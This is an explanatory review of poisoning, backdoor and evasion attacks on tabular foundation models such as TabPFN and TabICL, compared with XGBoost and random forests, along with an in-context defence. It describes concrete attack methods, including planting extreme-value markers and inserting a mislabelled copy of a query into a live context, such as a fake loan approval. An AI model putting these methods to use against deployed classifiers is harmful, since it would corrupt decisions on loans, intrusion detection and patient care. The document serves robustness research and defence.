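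### Could real traffic carry the marker?

The researchers wrote the marker directly into the rescaled numbers and did not ensure that real traffic could produce the resulting values. If flows last 20 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 30, a marker ten standard deviations above the mean corresponds to a flow of 320 seconds, which an attacker could create by holding a connection open. But if the marker is in a column for the share of packets with a certain flag, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.3, the required share is 3.3, which is impossible.

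Columns also depend on one another. A flow's average packet length can't exceed its maximum, so changing one column alone may produce a record of a flow that could not exist. Other columns measure the server's replies, which the attacker influences only indirectly. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) identifies the lack of such domain-specific constraints as a general obstacle to assessing tabular models.

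Rescaling also limits how extreme the marker can be. If a share $p$ of the rows carries the same extreme value and the operator rescales the table afterwards, those rows can be at most $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, because they raise both the mean and the spread. At 0.5% the limit is 14, so the marker in the ten-row attack is possible, but at 20% the limit falls to 2. The marked rows would still stand apart from the others, so the attack might work, but the experiment did not test it in this form.

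A check for impossible or extreme values would catch the strongest markers. Nassiri and colleagues list markers that add between 0.25 and 8 standard deviations, but give no success rates for the weaker ones, so it is unclear how inconspicuous a marker could be and still work.

### Are conventional models safer?

Nassiri and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a conventional method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The backdoor never succeeded against XGBoost, but they had trained it on the clean version of the 2,000 rows. The result shows that the marker alone does not fool a cleanly trained XGBoost model. It does not show whether XGBoost would resist the backdoor if trained on the poisoned table, and the researchers cite earlier work that planted strong backdoors in XGBoost through its training data.

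Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a different attack and gave conventional models the same poisoned rows as TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5. The attacker picks one query and replaces a random context row with an exact copy of that query, but with the wrong label. The test covered 30 two-class datasets with contexts of up to 2,400 rows. The table shows the share of correct predictions that a single copy reversed.

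| Model | Use of the poisoned rows | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Context | 53% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Context | 65% |
| Random forest | Training | 98.7% |
| CatBoost | Training | 52% |
| Logistic regression | Training | 1.8% |

Conventional training therefore gives no general protection. The random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows. In the standard method, any given row appears in about 63% of the samples, and a tree that grows to full depth can isolate that row and repeat its label. This would explain why one copy was nearly always enough. Logistic regression fits one set of feature weights to all the rows, which limits each row's influence, but it was also the least accurate model without an attack. Alparslan used default settings and chose the datasets because the foundation models perform well on them, so the ranking may not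 hold elsewhere.

Three copies with the wrong label reversed 94% of TabICLv2's predictions and 97% of TabPFN-3.5's. As a control, Alparslan added the same copies with the correct label. This reversed only one prediction across all datasets, models and numbers of copies, so the effect came from the wrong label rather than the duplication.

A single copy made up at least 0.04% of the context in these tests, and it harmed its target far more than 200 random label flips harmed the average query in the intrusion data. Accuracy on other queries barely changed, so an operator monitoring only overall performance would not notice the attack.

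Class averages gave TabICLv2 little protection, apparently because the query's own representation turned towards the wrong class while the averages hardly moved. In TabPFN-3.5, whose output is a weighted vote, the copy received only 31% of the weight on average when it reversed a prediction. The rest of the majority came from genuine rows of the wrong class, whose combined weight rose from 11% to 45%. Alparslan measured these quantities inside the models but did not intervene on them, so the measurements do not prove what caused the change.

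The effect varied widely between datasets. One copy reversed 43% of TabICLv2's predictions and 90% of TabPFN-3.5's on a breast-cancer dataset, and 55% and 63% respectively on a card-fraud dataset. On a dataset of pulsar observations, it reversed none for either model. None of the tasks involved network intrusion.

### Damage to the table as a whole

Biloš and colleagues used attacks that lower overall accuracy instead of reversing a chosen prediction, and retrained XGBoost on the same altered data. The table shows some of the average accuracies across 49 datasets, with the drop from accuracy on clean data in brackets.

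| Change | TabPFNv2 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| Labels flipped on the most central rows | 82.8% (2.6) | 78.2% (4.6) |
| Labels flipped near the class boundary | 84.3% (1.1) | 81.9% (0.9) |
| Extra noisy rows | 84.5% (0.9) | 82.1% (0.7) |
| Values replaced by their rank in the column | 75.6% (9.8) | 73.7% (9.1) |
| Main patterns weakened, minor ones amplified | 79.6% (5.8) | 75.8% (7.0) |

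TabPFNv2 had a higher average than XGBoost under all eight changes tested, but it was already 2.6 points ahead before any change. In three of the five cases in the table, it lost slightly more than XGBoost did. Under the rank change, the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The results give some reason to prefer TabPFNv2 for accuracy on damaged tables, but they do not show that it is less sensitive to damage.

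Biloš and colleagues argue that flipping central labels and replacing values with ranks exploit the particular ways TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 reach their answers, because a conventional neural network lost less under both. XGBoost's results on 24 datasets weaken this argument. XGBoost lost 4.8 points to the flipped labels, more than either foundation model, and 7.6 points to the ranks, close to TabPFNv2's 8.0.

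XGBoost's loss under the rank change is odd because decision trees use only the order of the values in a column, so a consistent change that preserves this order should not affect them. Another order-preserving change in the same test did not hurt XGBoost. The context and the queries may have been ranked separately, which would put them on different scales. If so, the rank result partly reflects this mismatch.

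### Altered queries and random noise

Evasion changes only the query, so it threatens both conventional and in-context models. Nassiri and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each model's output probabilities, used the network's gradients to alter test rows, and gave those rows to the original model. The attacker could change each feature by up to $\epsilon$ standard deviations. As a control, the researchers added random noise with the same maximum size.

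On CIC-IDS2017, the attack changed more predictions than noise did, by up to 38 percentage points on TabPFN-2.5 and up to 39 points on XGBoost. On TabICL, its advantage over noise was 35 points at $\epsilon = 0.05$ but only 0.6 points at $\epsilon = 0.5$. The attack's high success rate at $\epsilon = 0.5$ therefore reflects TabICL's general fragility on this dataset, which might also make it vulnerable to ordinary measurement errors. On N-BaIoT, the attack's largest advantage over noise was between 51 and 54 points for each of the three models.

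These gaps may somewhat overstate the value of the search. The noise was uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so its average size was half the limit, while the search could push every feature to the limit. Random changes of exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ would be a stricter control. The evasion rate also includes every changed prediction, even benign flows that the model now classifies as malicious, which an intruder would not want. As with the backdoor, the attacker could alter every feature without having to produce valid traffic.

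*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested altered queries that had to obey each dataset's limits on features and the relationships between them. The three datasets covered credit applications, phishing addresses and intensive-care patients. The attacker knew the model's weights and its whole context. The main attack first uses gradients and then, where needed, runs a slower search over many combinations of changes.

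The table shows the share of rows from the class of interest that each model recognised after the attack, with the share before the attack in brackets. STG is a neural network trained separately for each task. The last two rows of the table show results for the defence described below.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 9.0% (59.7) | 25.2% (97.1) | 30.8% (70.7) |
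| TabICL | 10.2% (59.6) | 20.2% (96.7) | 30.5% (75.5) |
| XGBoost | 10.3% (67.9) | 16.3% (97.4) | 35.7% (80.4) |
| Random forest | 27.5% (64.6) | 48.3% (95.9) | 11.0% (49.3) |
| STG | 52.6% (66.0) | 56.9% (93.3) | 63.6% (77.6) |
| TabPFNv2, altered context | 41.2% (60.4) | 69.4% (96.2) | 51.5% (70.7) |
| TabICL, altered context | 39.6% (60.3) | 75.6% (97.3) | 54.7% (76.2) |

The paper concludes that the foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised models. This holds for the comparison with STG, but the foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost, the kind of model they would often replace. An attacker who searched for longer could do better than the table suggests. On phishing, running the slower search for 200 rounds instead of 50 more than halved the share that each foundation model recognised.

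### Attacks that transfer to conventional models

An attacker who can't access a bank's or hospital's model can prepare altered rows using a substitute model. Tabular foundation models are convenient substitutes because they need only some labelled rows and no training. In the intensive-care data, rows altered to fool TabICL reduced the share that XGBoost recognised from 80.4% to 56.7%, a larger drop than any other substitute produced. They also reduced the random forest's share from 49.3% to 27.7%.

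Foundation models were not always the best choice for building the rows. On credit applications, rows built on TabPFNv2 left XGBoost with 32.7%, while rows built on VIME, a conventional neural network, left it with 10.2%. Credit rows built on either foundation model had almost no effect on STG.

Keeping the context secret protected the target much more on the credit data than on the intensive-care data. When the attacker used their own copy of TabPFNv2 with only a tenth of the target's context, the target recognised 46.0% of the credit rows, compared with 9.2% when the attacker had the whole context. The corresponding figures for the intensive-care data were 36.9% and 30.8%, so a tenth of the context was nearly as useful to the attacker as all of it.

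### Putting altered rows in the context as a defence

Adversarial training normally updates a model's weights, as in the adversarial pretraining of linear transformers. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* instead changes the context, a method it calls adversarial in-context learning. The defender splits the context into five parts and alters the rows in one part to fool the model when they are used as queries, with the other four parts as context. The altered rows then replace the originals but keep their correct labels. The defender repeats this for every part for up to 20 rounds, always starting from the original rows so that the changes don't accumulate.

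The method raised the share of rows that the models recognised under attack by 21 to 55 percentage points across the three datasets. Updating the weights on similar attacks helped much less, and the models then recognised at most 33% of rows under attack. The altered context usually had little effect on clean accuracy. The largest drop was from 83.6% to 81.5%, for TabICL on the intensive care data.

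The defence depended heavily on which attack the defender prepared with. When the defender used only the faster gradient attack to alter the context, TabPFNv2 recognised 94.7% of the phishing rows under that attack but 25.9% under the combined attack, almost the same as without a defence. For the strong results in the table, the defender prepared with the same attack that the test used, though with a smaller limit on the changes, so these results may not hold against a new kind of attack.

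On each dataset, at least one conventional network with adversarial training did better, recognising between 67% and 92% under the combined attack. But some of these networks failed badly on other datasets, while the foundation models improved on all three.

The defence assumes that the defender controls the context. An attacker who can write to the table could replace the protective rows or add others after the defender has prepared it. The paper suggests the method might also help against poisoning and backdoors but does not test this.

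### Carrying the results to another domain

The risk from poisoning depends first on who can write to the context and when their changes take effect. Alparslan distinguishes a frozen context, which the operator fixes in advance, from a live one, which the model reads from a working table at each prediction. With a live context, an employee who records past loan decisions could apply for a loan, add a copy of their application marked "approved", and delete the copy after the decision. Alparslan recommends restricting write access and logging and checking the context behind every prediction. In the experiment, a search for exact duplicates found every copy and flagged about 2% of clean queries.

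TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to a million context rows and, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), can process them once and reuse the result for later queries. A poisoned row added after that step has no effect until the operator processes the table again, and one that was already included continues to influence predictions until then, even if it is deleted.

A system that retrieves the most similar rows for each query would certainly select an exact copy of the query. There would then be far fewer genuine rows to offset the copy, but they would be the ones most like the query. Alparslan leaves this case for future work.

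An attacker without write access may also be able to influence the table. If an operator automatically adds recent traffic to the context, an attacker could send harmless flows with an unusual marker and let the operator correctly label them "benign". The attacker could then put the same marker on a malicious flow. This would combine the backdoor with clean labels, but none of these experiments tested it.

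Which features an attacker can change depends on the domain. Someone who posts fake news or hate speech writes the classifier's entire input, but an intruder controls only part of what a flow record measures. A loan applicant can misstate their income but usually can't edit the repayment history that a credit bureau holds. A patient has little control over a laboratory result, so the more plausible attacker is someone with access to the records. An evasion test that lets every feature vary would overstate the risk in these three tabular cases, although a few changeable features may still be enough for an attack to succeed.

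A backdoor also works only if its marker reaches the query intact. A pipeline that cuts off extreme values, or rounds or drops a column, would weaken or remove the marker before the model receives the row. Tests should therefore start with real packets, forms or measurements and run them through the whole pipeline.

The copying attack needs no marker, but the attacker must know the query's feature values in advance. A loan applicant may know most of them. An intruder would have to predict the exact statistics of a future flow, including delays caused by other traffic, and would probably manage only a near-copy. Alparslan only tested exact copies, so it is unknown how close a near-copy must be to work.
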